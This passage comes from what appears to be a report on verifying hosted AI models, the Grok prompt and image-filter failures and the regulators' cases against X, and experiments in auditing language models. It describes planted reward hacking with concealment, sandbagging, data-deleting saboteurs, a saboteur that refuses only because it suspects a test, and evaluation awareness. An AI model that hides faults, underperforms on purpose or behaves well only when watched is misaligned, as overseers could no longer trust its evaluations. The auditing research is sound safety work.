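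Comparing an endpoint's answers with its own earlier ones, as Gao and colleagues suggest, cannot show whether the earlier answers came from the version the developer evaluated. Evaluators with early access could instead save a model's answers to a private set of KBF questions before release, then ask the public service the same questions afterwards. A match would be good evidence that the model was similar, though not that it had the same filters or system prompt. Some developers publish their system prompts, but this helps only if users can tell that the published text is in use. Inspecting a model's internals would not show which model the public gets either.

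Developers could also cooperate with auditors. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution*, propose that an auditor hold a secret list of words for each model. The provider would use an add-on from the auditor that makes the model favour those words in the reasoning summary shown to users. The auditor could later recognise the pattern in a summary without access to the provider's systems. But this check alone would not detect a provider that generated the summary with the right model and the answer with a cheaper one.

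### Hardware attestation

A stronger form of cooperation uses a secure chip that calculates a hash of the software and weights as it loads them. The hash is a short number that changes if anyone alters even one bit. The chip signs the hash with a secret key from the manufacturer. The user's software checks the signature and compares the hash with the one it expects. If the signature is valid and the hashes match, the user knows which program and weights the chip loaded, without seeing the weights.

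*Verifiable AI Inference* (dcolley, 2026), an online survey, describes attestation on Nvidia's H100 and Blackwell chips as the practical option, and mentions a Tinfoil product that includes the model's weights in the chip's measurement. Attestation needs far less computation than cryptographic proofs because the chip runs the model only once. But the provider needs suitable hardware throughout its service. In 2025 Anthropic was running Claude on chips from Amazon, Nvidia and Google, and a user's request could go to any of them.

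Users have to trust the chip's maker and, to some extent, whoever has physical access to the chip. noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* notes that Nvidia's guarantees for the H100 exclude sophisticated physical attacks. The provider being checked owns or rents the machines, so it may also be best placed to tamper with them.

The hash is useful only if someone independent knows what it stands for. Cai, Shi and colleagues consider secure hardware the most robust option, but say that it requires open-source software and a way to distribute or verify the hashes of the weights. Attestation also can't show that the software works properly. Some of the mistakes behind the 2025 faults were in Anthropic's own code or in the tools that prepared it, so an attestation report during the faults could have correctly confirmed that the company's servers were running its code. The measurement also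 wouldn't cover a filter on another server.

### Cryptographic proofs of computation

A cryptographic proof removes the need to trust a chip. The provider publishes a commitment, a short number that, like a hash, ties it to one set of weights. It can then supply a proof with each answer that those weights produced that exact text from the user's prompt.

The verifier can check the calculation without rerunning the model. A proof system turns the calculation into a huge number of equations that all hold if every step is correct. Suppose each equation should come to zero. If each result is multiplied by an unpredictable random number, the sum will be zero when every equation holds and almost certainly nonzero when any fails. The provider has to fix all its intermediate values before it learns the random numbers, so it can't adjust those values to hide an error. Further steps let the verifier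 check the sum without going through every equation.

*IMMACULATE* (Guo, Qu and colleagues, 2026) argues that any such audit must add little overhead for honest providers and keep their models secret. Current systems only partly meet these demands. According to *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), an older system, zkLLM, took 388 seconds to prove one run of Llama-2-7B, a fairly small model. The paper proposes a method that takes milliseconds, but the proof is about 19 times larger and contains values from one path through the network instead of covering the whole calculation, so it presumably gives less assurance about any single answer.

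In *Sable*, Solberg (2026) proves the whole calculation for much larger models. For a 32-billion-parameter model and 4,096 tokens, the proof takes 92.5 seconds on one graphics processor, 41 to 50 times as long as computing the text. It costs 6.4 cents, or about $16 per million tokens, which is roughly 50 times the price Fang and colleagues recorded in March 2026 for output from a model of similar size.

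Proving every answer makes little sense for ordinary chat because it takes so much computing, but an auditor could demand proofs for a random sample. Proving one answer in 1,000 would add about 5 per cent to the computing. If a provider used a substitute model for 10 per cent of its answers, 44 random checks would have a 99 per cent chance of detecting it, as long as the provider could not predict which answers the auditor would pick.

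Sable does not hide the weights completely. Solberg estimates that about 20,000 proofs would leak a closed model's weights, so he recommends Sable only for open-weight models. He also describes FlashProve, a system from Anthropic that does hide the weights. FlashProve works on Llama 4 Maverick, the model from the LMArena dispute, and proves about 111 tokens a second on one H100 chip. By default, each proof covers only the next token after a passage of up to 1,024 tokens. FlashProve also does not check the random sampling used at higher temperatures or detect that a provider has cut an answer short.

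Both systems also require the provider to change the model. A proof requires one exact result, but the usual arithmetic on graphics processors gives slightly different results depending on the chip and how many requests it handles at once. Sable therefore replaces the model with a version that uses only whole numbers. On a set of Wikipedia text, the whole-number version of Qwen2.5-32B chose the same most likely token as the original at 86.3 per cent of positions. Whole-number versions of two newer models scored within 1.7 percentage points of the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics. The difference may be harmless, but a safety evaluation of the original would not automatically apply to the version a provider can prove it is running.

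A valid proof also doesn't show where the weights came from or how they were tested. An evaluator would have to publish the commitment to the exact version it examined along with its results. Users could then check that the service they pay for uses the same commitment. If LMArena had published a commitment to the version of Maverick its voters were judging, anyone could have seen within minutes that it did not match the model Meta had released.

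## Grok's instructions, its image filter and the regulators

Grok is the chatbot of xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. It runs as a separate app and also has an account on Musk's social network X, where anyone can tag it in a post and get a public reply, so its failures are unusually easy to see. It failed publicly in May 2025, July 2025 and the following winter, and each time the explanation depended on instructions or filters that only xAI could inspect. In the winter episode, Grok edited photographs of real people to make them appear undressed, and regulators with legal powers became involved.

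### The prompt change of May 2025

On 14 May 2025, people who asked Grok about ordinary subjects, such as business software, began getting answers about "white genocide" in South Africa, a claim that lacks good evidence. Users and journalists shared screenshots. xAI said in a statement, which VentureBeat printed in full, that at about 3:15 that morning somebody had bypassed its review of prompt changes and edited the X bot's system prompt to make it give a particular response on a political topic. xAI did not name the person, give the wording or explain how the change got through.

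A language model generates each word of its answer from all the text it is given, which begins with the system prompt. The operator's servers add this prompt to every request, so an edit changes the answers for every user from their next request, without any change to the weights. OpenAI had relied on this a few weeks earlier, when it edited ChatGPT's prompt to reduce flattery. Operators can use such edits to respond quickly in an emergency, but one employee can also alter a product for millions of people overnight.

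xAI promised to prevent unreviewed changes, set up a team to watch Grok's answers around the clock, and publish its system prompts on GitHub, a site where programmers share files and track changes to them. It had some ground to make up. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* notes that the company had also blamed an unauthorised change in February, when Grok briefly censored some sources.

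Grok also questioned the accepted number of Jews killed in the Holocaust. The Decoder reported that xAI did not at first say whether the May change was responsible. xAI later said it was, but its statement did not include the wording of the altered instruction, so outsiders could not try it on Grok to see whether it had that effect. Grok generated a reply blaming a "rogue employee", but the reply is not further evidence, because a language model has no record of who edits its prompt.

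### Published prompts and the posts of July 2025

Publishing Grok's prompts was real progress. TechYes' *xAI posts Grok’s behind-the-scenes prompts* reports that xAI and Anthropic were among the few major AI companies found to have made their prompts public. xAI keeps the prompts for both the chat assistant and the bot on X in one public repository, with a history of changes.

In the week of 7 July 2025, Grok posted antisemitic comments on X. xAI reversed recent changes to the prompt and published an explanation that blamed instructions including the line "You tell it like it is", which went on to say that Grok was not afraid to offend politically correct people. Willison points out in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt* that this text does not appear in the history of xAI's published prompts. By xAI's account, then, Grok had been running on instructions that the public could not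 read, two months after the company had promised to publish them.

This may not have been deliberate. The file on GitHub is separate from the prompt xAI's servers send to the model, and someone had to update the public copy by hand. Willison called this process clearly inadequate and wanted the repository to update automatically whenever xAI deployed a new prompt. Even an automatically updated copy would not prove much, since a company could add further instructions for one product or group of users. Proof would require something like the hardware attestation that can tie a service to a particular set of weights.

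People can also try to get a chatbot to reveal its prompt and compare the result with the published file. Willison passed on a report that Grok 4 Heavy, the version in a $300-a-month plan, refused to reveal its prompt. He then added that the refusal might be a display fault, and that Heavy might have searched for and found the ordinary Grok 4's prompt, so a prompt someone had extracted might not be Heavy's own. He concluded that it was impossible to tell.

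The public history was still useful, because without it nobody could have noticed the missing line. Outsiders can catch a company contradicting its published record, but they cannot confirm that the record is complete, even if they find no contradictions.

### Pictures of real people

In late December 2025, X users found that they could reply to someone's photograph and ask Grok to put the person in a bikini or remove their clothes. Grok posted the altered picture publicly. The targets were mainly women and girls, according to Common Sense Media's *Grok and @grok on X*, and some were children.

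Grok's safeguards were too weak for a tool that edits photographs of strangers, and this time the failure did not require a hidden edit to the prompt. Some of the weakness was in xAI's published safety instructions. Belanger reported in *Grok assumes users seeking images of underage girls have “good intent”* that the instructions, posted on GitHub, prohibited helping anyone who clearly intended to make child sexual abuse material. But they also told Grok to assume good intent and said that words such as "teenage" or "girl" did not necessarily mean that a person was underage. xAI had last updated the instructions two months earlier. Publishing them did help here, because critics could point to a specific rule, but critics could not show how much that rule contributed to the failure or what filters ran alongside it.

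Riana Pfefferkorn, a researcher interviewed by the American broadcaster PBS, said she had no view into Grok's internal safety systems, but thought good safeguards were difficult to build because users are so inventive. An expert cited by Belanger thought xAI could easily adjust Grok to block images of child abuse. The two views are compatible, because xAI could easily delete a bad instruction and still fail to stop everyone who rewords a request. A photograph also doesn't show whether the person consented, and a filter can only estimate their age. Refusing all sexualised edits of real people is the dependable course, though it also blocks some harmless ones.

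### What researchers counted

Because Grok posted its pictures publicly, outsiders could collect them without xAI's help. The non-profit AI Forensics analysed 20,000 images that Grok generated between 25 December and 1 January. Fortune (2026) reports that 2 per cent, or about 400, showed someone who appeared to be 18 or younger. Thirty of the images, or 0.15 per cent of the sample, were of young or very young women or girls in bikinis or transparent clothes. The same share of Grok's total output would be a large number of images.

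Another researcher watched the Grok account for 24 hours and estimated that it produced more than 6,000 images an hour that were "sexually suggestive or nudifying". The German broadcaster DW reports three million sexualised images in less than two weeks, an average of at least 8,900 an hour. The two rates are of the same order of magnitude, which is some reassurance that neither is wildly wrong. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) cites the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, for the figure of at least 23,000 images of child sexual abuse.

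These numbers measure slightly different things. "Sexually suggestive" covers many legal pictures, including some that people may have requested of themselves. AI Forensics judged age by appearance and included people who looked 18, although 18-year-olds are adults. Its percentages describe Grok's wider output only if the sample was representative. These limits don't cast doubt on the scale, but a large sample doesn't provide the facts a court would need to decide whether a particular image was illegal, such as who was in it, how old they were and whether they had agreed. The counts also cover what Grok posted on X far better than what people made privately in the app.

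### Whether the restrictions worked

X first blamed users. On 3 January its Safety account warned that people who prompted Grok to make illegal content would face consequences, including suspension. Ars Technica's *X blames users for Grok-generated CSAM; no fixes announced* (2026) found that the statement neither apologized nor announced a change to Grok. Ars Technica also established that Grok had written a contrite post, which some readers took as the company's apology, at a user's request. xAI answered Fortune's questions with an automatic message, "Legacy Media Lies". According to Insurance Journal's *Chatbot Grok Makes Sexual Images of Kids as Users Test AI Guardrails* (2026), an xAI employee wrote on X that the team was looking into tightening the safeguards. But on 6 January, requests for a "transparent bikini" still worked.

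By 15 January, X had told Ofcom, the British communications regulator, that it had introduced measures to stop people using the Grok account to create intimate images. The first images in the AI Forensics sample dated from three weeks earlier.

Later checks suggest that the problem was not solved. Reuters found that Grok still sexualised pictures of people even when the user said those people had not consented, according to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026). This is damaging because Grok did not have to infer whether they had consented. In June, Wired found dozens of sexual deepfakes of celebrities and an American politician on Grok.com, according to Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d'héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026). People could have made some of those pictures before January, so they are better evidence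 that xAI had failed to remove old material than that the new filter had failed. But guides to getting round the restrictions were also circulating openly.

Neither check gives a failure rate. Nobody outside the company appears to have sent Grok the same set of requests before and after 15 January, which would have shown how well the restrictions worked. The restrictions may have greatly reduced the number of images while still letting determined users through.

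### The cases in Brussels and London

The European Commission, which enforces the European Union's Digital Services Act, was in touch with X about Grok's antisemitic posts by 10 July 2025, according to Kroet (2025), in *EU Commission talking to X about Grok's antisemitic comments*. It sent formal questions about Grok ten weeks later, on 19 September, but responded faster to the images.

| | European Commission | Ofcom |
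|---|---|---|
| Law | Digital Services Act | Online Safety Act 2023 |
| First step on the images | Order to keep documents, early January 2026 | Contact with X, 5 January 2026 |
| Formal investigation | 26 January | 12 January |
| Main question | Did X assess and reduce the risks of adding Grok to its platform? | Did X assess the risk of illegal content, keep users from seeing it and remove it quickly? |
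| Latest position | Undecided on 3 December | Open, with a narrower scope since 14 October |

Both laws deal mainly with how a platform manages risk, so a regulator does not have to prove that X intended any particular image. The European law requires very large platforms to assess the risks of their services every year, and also before they introduce a feature with a critical effect on those risks. In *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026), the European Commission says it suspects that X added Grok without meeting these duties. It is much easier to prove that a document is missing than that a filter is faulty. Vergnolle found that none of X's three annual reports mentioned Grok as a risk, and that one of them rated the spread of child sexual abuse material a "low risk item". Vergnolle also argues that each version of Grok is either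 part of X or closely enough related to count, though X could argue that Grok is a separate service.

The Commission could have imposed interim measures but did not. heise online's *Sexual deepfakes from Grok on X* explains that the Commission saw no need for immediate action because X had repeatedly tried to adjust its filters. More than ten months later there is no decision. The Commission's previous case against X suggests this pace is normal. That case opened in December 2023 and led two years later to a €120 million fine for deceptive design, poor advertising transparency and giving researchers too little data.

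Ofcom opened its case a week after first contacting X, and sent legally binding demands for information the week after that. In February and March, its staff used Ofcom-controlled accounts to test X, and Grok on X. Ofcom announced the tests in its *Transparency notice* (2023), which it updates when new research begins. Its *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) gives no results for Grok from those tests, but says the evidence revealed another fault that let some accounts see pornography without proving their age. X fixed the fault immediately, and Ofcom set aside the child-protection part of the case to concentrate on illegal content. Ofcom has not announced a provisional finding, and planned another update before the end of 2026.

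In January, Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok, and California's attorney general opened an investigation of xAI. Indian officials said that X had "accepted its mistake" and promised stronger safeguards, according to BABL AI's *Ofcom Opens Probe into X as Global Regulators Move Against Grok*.

### What the regulators could demand

Users can show that Grok produced a particular picture, and researchers can collect thousands of them, but neither group can find out which filters xAI was running in December, whether anyone had tested them, or what staff had warned about. Vergnolle cites internal documents that put Grok's safety team at two or three members for most of 2025, but outsiders learned this only through the press.

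Regulators can require companies to answer their questions, and Ofcom can fine those that don't reply accurately, completely and on time. The Commission can also interview people and carry out inspections, according to its announcement, which IT-Online reprinted. In January it ordered X to keep all internal documents and data about Grok until the end of 2026, GDN Online reports in *EU Commission has ordered X to retain all Grok documents*. The order is particularly important for prompts and filters, because the company can overwrite them in minutes and nobody could reconstruct the old versions from Grok's answers. It expires within weeks unless the Commission extends it.

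If Ofcom finds a breach, it can fine X up to £18 million or 10 per cent of its qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. In the most serious ongoing cases, it can ask a court to order advertisers and payment companies to withdraw, or internet providers to block the site.

The public sees little of what regulators collect. Ofcom (2026) says strict rules limit what it can share during an investigation, so for now X's users have to trust the regulator as well as the company.

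The Online Safety Act also leaves out part of Grok. Ofcom concluded on 3 February that it could not investigate the creation of illegal images by the standalone Grok service. The Act covers what users share with each other and what they find through search, but it generally doesn't cover a picture that a chatbot makes for one person. Pornographic pictures are an exception, and the provider has to check users' ages. Wired later found its deepfakes on Grok.com, the standalone site. The Information Commissioner's Office, Britain's data-protection regulator, can investigate more of the product. Also on 3 February, it opened an investigation of both X and xAI that covers Grok's development. It is examining whether the companies built in safeguards against misuse of people's personal data.

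### Who is responsible, and the objection from free expression

X held in January that the person who writes an illegal request is to blame. xAI took this further in July 2026, when it sued a South Carolina man for allegedly using Grok to make child sexual abuse material. *xAI's first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that this was the company's first such case, and that it was meanwhile defending suits that seek to hold xAI itself responsible. Punishing users is reasonable, but it does not answer the charge against the company. xAI chose to let strangers edit each other's photographs and to post the results, and it could have refused those requests in advance. SpaceX, xAI's parent company, put the legal risks connected with Grok at more than €460 million in the papers for its stock-market listing, according to Clubic.

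Critics of online-safety laws argue that a regulator able to fine or block a platform over what people post will also end up suppressing lawful speech. Companies may remove too much as a precaution, and blocking X would silence millions of people who had never used Grok to make images. Vergnolle notes that the US administration has pressed Europe to scale back its enforcement. Ofcom accepts part of the critics' argument. It says that the law sets a high bar for blocking, and that it is unlikely to seek blocking orders routinely because they could affect freedom of expression.

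The objection is strongest against blocking and against official pressure over Grok's political answers. A government that can demand changes to a prompt because it dislikes a chatbot's opinions could easily abuse that power, even if the opinions in July 2025 were vile. The objection is weak against a duty to stop sexual images of children, which are illegal whoever makes them, or of adults who have not consented. It is also weak against Ofcom's demand for records, which does not restrict anyone's speech.

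It is harder to decide what a regulator should be able to do in the first few days. *Online Safety Act* (Griffiths, 2026), a letter to a House of Lords committee, says that blocking through the courts cannot be particularly quick, and that even an interim order needs about as much evidence as a full one. Griffiths, who runs Ofcom's online-safety work, suggests lowering the threshold for interim orders and giving the regulator a new power, with limits and safeguards, to order a company to act in urgent cases. In early January, an order to switch off one image-editing feature for a few weeks could have prevented many of the pictures, and it would have harmed free expression far less than blocking X.

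## Experiments on how much access auditors need

Regulators could order X to hand over records about Grok, but most auditors get only the access that a developer agrees to give them. Real audits are a poor guide to how much access auditors need, because when an auditor finds nothing wrong with a deployed model, nobody can tell whether the model is sound or the auditor missed a fault. Researchers therefore plant faults in models, give auditors different kinds of access to them, and count the faults the auditors find.

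### A hidden objective

In 2025 Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a language model to seek high scores by exploiting flaws in the scoring (reward hacking) and to conceal this objective. They then ran an auditing game, in which investigators look for a fault that someone else has planted. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found the objective. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) adds that access to the weights and training data led to success, while the team with only the programming interface failed.

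One team's failure is weak evidence that auditors need white-box access. The successful approach also relied on the training data, and an auditor who searches that data may find signs of an objective without examining the model's internals.

Anthropic later ran the game with AI agents, which, unlike people, can play it repeatedly without remembering the answer. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that a single agent solved the game in 13 per cent of attempts and often fixed on an early guess. Pooling the findings of many agents raised the rate to 42 per cent. The agents needed both a search tool for the training data and interpretability tools, which turn a model's internal activity into a readable form. Anthropic had developed the agents on this game, so they might do worse on an unfamiliar model.

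### AuditBench

Sheshadri and colleagues wanted a broader test, so they planted 14 behaviours in versions of the open-weight model Llama 3.3 70B. One behaviour was a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests, and another was giving Anthropic researchers nothing but positive feedback. They made four models for each behaviour, 56 in all, training two on example conversations and two on invented documents that described the behaviour. They then trained all the models not to confess, using a milder method on half and a harsher one on the rest.

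An agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It made ten guesses at the end of each investigation, and succeeded if any of them matched the planted behaviour. This scoring is generous, because a real auditor has no answer key to show which guess is right.

| What the agent had besides ordinary chat | Success rate |
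|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Conversations from an automated tester, Petri | 30.9% |
| A tool that alters internal activity to make the model more honest | 22.3% |
| A second model that writes openings for the target's answers | 51.6% |
| A second model that gets the target to write the user's messages | 53.2% |
| A second model that gets the target to continue plain text | 58.0% |

The three best tools are classed as black-box, but they all need more than a chat window because the tester has to write the start of the model's answer or bypass the chat format. An auditor with an ordinary customer account would be closer to the 35.5 per cent.

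White-box tools raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent on the models that had learned from documents and had the milder training against confession. On models with the harsher training, they lowered it by nearly four percentage points. The agent often used the tools badly. For example, it wasted effort on false leads when the honesty tool led models to admit to faults they did not have. These results are better evidence of what one small model can do with white-box tools than of what a skilled person could find with them.

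The kind of fault matters too. In *How to train your model organism* (2026), three white-box tools helped an agent find planted racial bias, but one of them made the agent worse at finding age bias. The way researchers plant a fault can matter as much as the auditor's tools. Averaged across tools, Sheshadri and colleagues' agent succeeded 51.3 per cent of the time on the easiest group of models and 22.2 per cent on the hardest, which had learned from conversations and undergone the harsher training.

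### Underperformance and sabotage

In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) made the auditors' task harder. One team prepared five models, two of which were sandbagging, meaning that they deliberately scored below their ability on some tests. The other three were honest but had distracting habits, such as overusing double negatives.

A second team of three or four people spent up to 160 person-hours on the models. They could try different prompts and examine internal activity, but they classified only one of the five models correctly. They missed one sandbagger and wrongly flagged all three honest models as sandbagging. After another 80 person-hours, with permission to train the models, they classified two of the five correctly, still slightly worse than guessing.

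Training was more useful for removing sandbagging than for detecting it. Training on a single worked example of a test question could restore a sandbagging model's full performance. But it sometimes also raised the scores of models that were not sandbagging, so a higher score did not prove sandbagging. Evaluators could still use this method to measure a model's capabilities if the developer allows fine-tuning.

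Anthropic had more success when it tested its own pre-release audit. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three models to sabotage the company's work, for instance by deleting data, and added two harmless ones. An automated tester generated about 2,100 conversations, and one researcher used the results to identify all five models correctly within two hours. The automated reports alone exposed only one saboteur, because averages over thousands of conversations hid the clearest examples.

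This researcher relied mostly on reading conversations, while Taylor and colleagues' auditors failed even though they could look inside the models. But the saboteurs had not been trained to hide what they did, so how well a model conceals a fault may matter more than how much access the auditor has.

These success rates don't measure how likely an audit is to catch a fault in a deployed model. Sheshadri and colleagues note that fine-tuning changes a small and fairly readable part of a model, which may make planted behaviours easier to find than ones that develop gradually. But a team that trains a model specifically to fool auditors may produce a fault that is harder to catch than an accidental one. Planted faults are more useful for comparing tools on the same models than for estimating how often audits would succeed in practice.

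### Varying three resources at once

Auditing games usually compare a few fixed packages of access. Goyal and colleagues instead varied three resources separately: how much of the model the auditor can see (ℓ), the number of queries (n), and the size of the auditor's analysis program (p), which they treat as the auditor's computing capacity. At the lowest level of access, the auditor sees only the model's answer. The next level adds the numerical scores behind the answer, and further levels add the model's hidden layers (the successive stages of its internal calculation), starting with the one nearest the output.

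The analysis program is a small neural network called a probe. Goyal and colleagues first choose something to find out, ψ, such as the size of a bias, and a measure of success. They then train the probe, h, on cases where they already know the right answer, so that it learns to turn the available information, S, into an estimate:

ψ̂ = h(S)

They repeat this for every combination of resources, r = (ℓ, n, p), trying several probe designs and keeping the best score, P(r), for each. They then connect the combinations with equal scores to form level curves, like the contour lines that connect points of equal height on a map.

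Suppose an auditor who sees only a model's answers needs 400 queries to reach a certain accuracy, while an auditor who also sees one hidden layer needs 100. Seeing the layer therefore saves 300 queries at that accuracy, and a company that wants to keep the layer secret could offer the extra queries instead. If no number of queries is enough to reach that accuracy without the layer, extra queries can't replace access to it.

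| Task | Models audited | Queries | Probe size (parameters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate a fairness gap | 1,650 small classifiers | 4 to 100 per estimate | 500 to 200,000 |
| Detect a substituted answer | 1,500 small classifiers | 1 to 1,400 per model | 500 to 100,000 |
| Detect lies | 4 language models | 100 to 3,000 conversations per model | about 1,200 to 30,000 |

Goyal and colleagues score the fairness task by mean absolute error, the average distance between the estimate and the true value. They score the other two tasks by AUROC. In lie detection, AUROC is the probability that the probe gives a randomly chosen lie a higher score than a randomly chosen honest reply. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

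The level curves use the best of 64 runs on the test data, so they somewhat overstate performance. But a better method might achieve more with the same resources.

### Estimating a fairness gap

The fairness gap here is the difference between a model's average predictions for two groups:

Δ = |average prediction for group 1 − average prediction for group 0|

Goyal and colleagues trained 1,650 classifiers with gaps of different sizes between two groups' approval rates. If a model approves 60 per cent of applicants in one group and 45 per cent in the other, the gap is 0.15. They used 1,155 of the classifiers to train the probes, 253 for the final test and the rest for tuning.

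Larger probes reduced the error by 0.02 to 0.10, depending on the number of queries. With probes of at least 10,000 parameters, more queries reduced it by 0.04 to 0.10. More access reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03.

Access matters little because the gap is defined entirely by the model's outputs, which the auditor can already see. The main difficulty is having too few outputs. In the example above, an auditor who simply counted approvals among 50 applicants from each group would estimate the gap with a standard error of about 10 percentage points. With 5,000 applicants from each group, the standard error would be about 1 point.

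### Detecting a substituted answer

A dishonest developer could run the model on a different input from the auditor's and report that answer. If the auditor asks about an applicant the model would reject, the developer could report the model's approval of a similar applicant. Goyal and colleagues simulated this with 1,500 classifiers. For each query, they picked the closest input that received the opposite answer with similar confidence.

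When the auditor saw only the yes-or-no answer, separation stayed at about 0.50 regardless of the number of queries. Averaged over all query counts and probe sizes, seeing the model's numerical score added 0.08 to separation, the last hidden layer added 0.06, the middle layer added almost nothing and the first layer added 0.05. More queries helped up to about 100 per model, and larger probes rarely helped.

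Access matters here because a bare "yes" looks the same whichever input produced it. The first hidden layer probably retains more information about the input, so the auditor can notice that the input doesn't match the question. But the average gains add up to a separation of only about 0.69, so access to every layer was far from a reliable defence.

The experiment also assumes that the developer hands over the model's real internal activity for the wrong input. A developer willing to falsify answers might falsify that too, though Goyal and colleagues expect several layers to be harder to fake than one answer. A cryptographic proof of the computation would address the problem more directly, without showing the auditor any layers.

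These classifiers take only five numbers as input. The probes also learned from more than 1,000 similar models for which the researchers already knew the correct answers, and an auditor of a single deployed chatbot has no such collection. The reasons access matters for one task and not the other probably apply to larger models, but the exact number of queries needed to make up for less access probably does not.

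### Detecting lies

The third task used four open-weight language models: Mistral 24B, Gemma 27B, Llama 70B and Qwen 72B. The system prompt told each model either to answer truthfully or to deceive, and the user asked whether a statement was true. A wrong answer counted as a lie if the model had been told to deceive and answered the same question correctly when not told to deceive. Each model produced about 5,000 conversations covering roughly 450 statements. The probe received the question and reply but not the system prompt, and was tested on statements that were not in its training data.

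The hidden layer nearest the output increased separation by 0.13 on average, and each further layer added 0.01 or less. The table shows how access and data interacted.

| | 100 conversations | 3,000 conversations |
|---|---|---|
| No hidden layers | about 0.73 | 0.90 |
| One hidden layer | 0.92 | 0.98 |

Thirty times as much data did not quite make up for the missing layer. With 3,000 conversations, making the probe 25 times larger raised separation by at most 0.035. The results also depended on the model. Mistral was the only model for which more data could compensate for the missing layers. With only the text of the reply, separation ranged from 0.78 for Mistral to 0.91 for Gemma, so a rule based on tests of Gemma might give Mistral's auditors too little access.

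Goyal and colleagues then tried the probes, without retraining, on three other kinds of lie, in which the model denied knowing an answer after the user stated a harmful intention, changed its answer under similar pressure, or contradicted its established self-description. With the most data and full access, average separation fell from 0.99 on familiar lies to 0.67 on unfamiliar ones. For answers changed under pressure, it was 0.49 on Llama and 0.47 on Mistral, no better than guessing.

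More training data often made performance on unfamiliar lies slightly worse, and more access sometimes did too. The probes may have learned to recognise the effects of an instruction to deceive, which would be absent when a model lies for another reason. An auditor's lie detector could therefore work very well on the cases in its training data and still miss the lies that matter. Larger probes helped a little, adding 0.03 on average.

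### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness threatens all these methods, because a model that behaves well whenever it recognises a test can pass without being safe. The Decoder's *AI models can spot when they're being tested and act differently* describes a 2025 study of the problem by researchers from the MATS training programme and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception. The study used 1,000 conversations and task records from 61 datasets. It found that leading models could distinguish tests from real use almost as well as people could, but tended to overestimate how likely they were to be in a test.

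A model's ability to recognise tests matters if it changes the model's behaviour. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) describes an experiment with OpenAI's o3, a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. When researchers removed passages in which o3 suspected a test, its rate of covert actions rose from 13.2 to 24.2 per cent. In a separate comparison, inserting such passages reduced the rate from 24.5 to 18.6 per cent. This is good evidence that suspecting a test improved o3's behaviour. Researchers could not have run the experiment through an ordinary chat window.

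Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) warn in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* that the method could give misleading results if a model recognises that somebody has edited its earlier text and acts on this.

Models do not always write down their suspicion that they are being tested. In tests of Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic found explicit signs of evaluation awareness in 0.8 per cent of cases and signs only in the model's internal activity in 6.5 per cent. The second figure depends on how accurately Anthropic's tools interpret that activity.

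One of Treutlein and colleagues' saboteurs shows how this could defeat an auditor. Somebody in a simulated company pressed the saboteur to release another AI system without permission. In its reasoning, the saboteur mentioned its hidden goal and considered whether the situation was a test, in which case refusing might give it more freedom for sabotage later. It then refused. An auditor who saw only the refusal would have recorded good behaviour.

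### Who appears to be asking

An auditor's identity can also affect a test. *User awareness in frontier models*, by Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues, examines how Claude treats different users. The research organisation Transluce published it in August 2026. The researchers made up accounts for 280 people in four groups of 70: well-known people in AI, invented people with the same employers, celebrities from other fields, and ordinary Americans. Claude saw each user's name, job and e-mail address through Claude Code, which normally gives the model the e-mail address on a customer's account.

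Everybody then asked the same questions, about 100 for each task. Claude had to predict its own behaviour in ethical dilemmas, estimate its chance of solving hard problems, grade answers, and respond to requests that might or might not be harmful. Compared with how it treated ordinary people, when Claude was dealing with well-known people in AI:

- it was 1.4 percentage points less confident that it would do what it had said it would;
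- it gave itself a 1.5-point lower chance of solving the problems;
- it graded answers 0.11 points lower on a ten-point scale.

These averages are small, but the effects were much larger for some people. For Amanda Askell, who leads the training of Claude's character at Anthropic, Claude's confidence in its own behaviour fell by 5 points, nearly eight standard deviations from the average for ordinary users. Claude was also 7.3 points less likely to treat her borderline requests as suspicious. Zhong and colleagues found no sign that she or anyone else had sought special treatment.

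Zhong and colleagues also compared how 24 models from six families responded to Askell and to ordinary users. Twenty-two were less confident with Askell, and the difference was statistically significant for 16 of them. The latest GPT and Claude models mentioned the user's identity in under 3 per cent of their reasoning, compared with 30 per cent for the older Claude Opus 4.5. The researchers may have missed some mentions by Claude Sonnet 5 and Sonnet 4.6, the models in the main experiment, because they could read only summaries of those models' reasoning.

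The study mostly measured what models said they would do rather than what they did on important tasks. Zhong and colleagues also expanded only the tasks that had shown an effect in a small trial. Tasks with clearer right answers had not shown one, so auditors should not expect the same shifts on every task.

Auditors can check for this problem with black-box access by sending the same requests under different names. Evaluation awareness is harder to check for, because every request auditors send is part of a test. Replaying real customers' conversations would help, but the developer holds most of those.

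### The dispute over deeper access

Apollo Research wants outside evaluators to receive a model's full reasoning, its internal activity, permission to fine-tune it, and versions with fewer safeguards. If a developer can suppress a model's internal signs of recognising a test, Apollo wants outsiders to be able to do so too. When Anthropic suppressed these signs in Claude Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, some kinds of bad behaviour increased. Apollo evaluates models for the leading developers, so it would benefit from better access, but the o3 experiment supports its case.

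Auditors would still need to check internal readings against behaviour. The honesty tool in AuditBench made models confess to faults they did not have, and suppressing evaluation awareness might similarly cause misbehaviour that would not occur in ordinary use.

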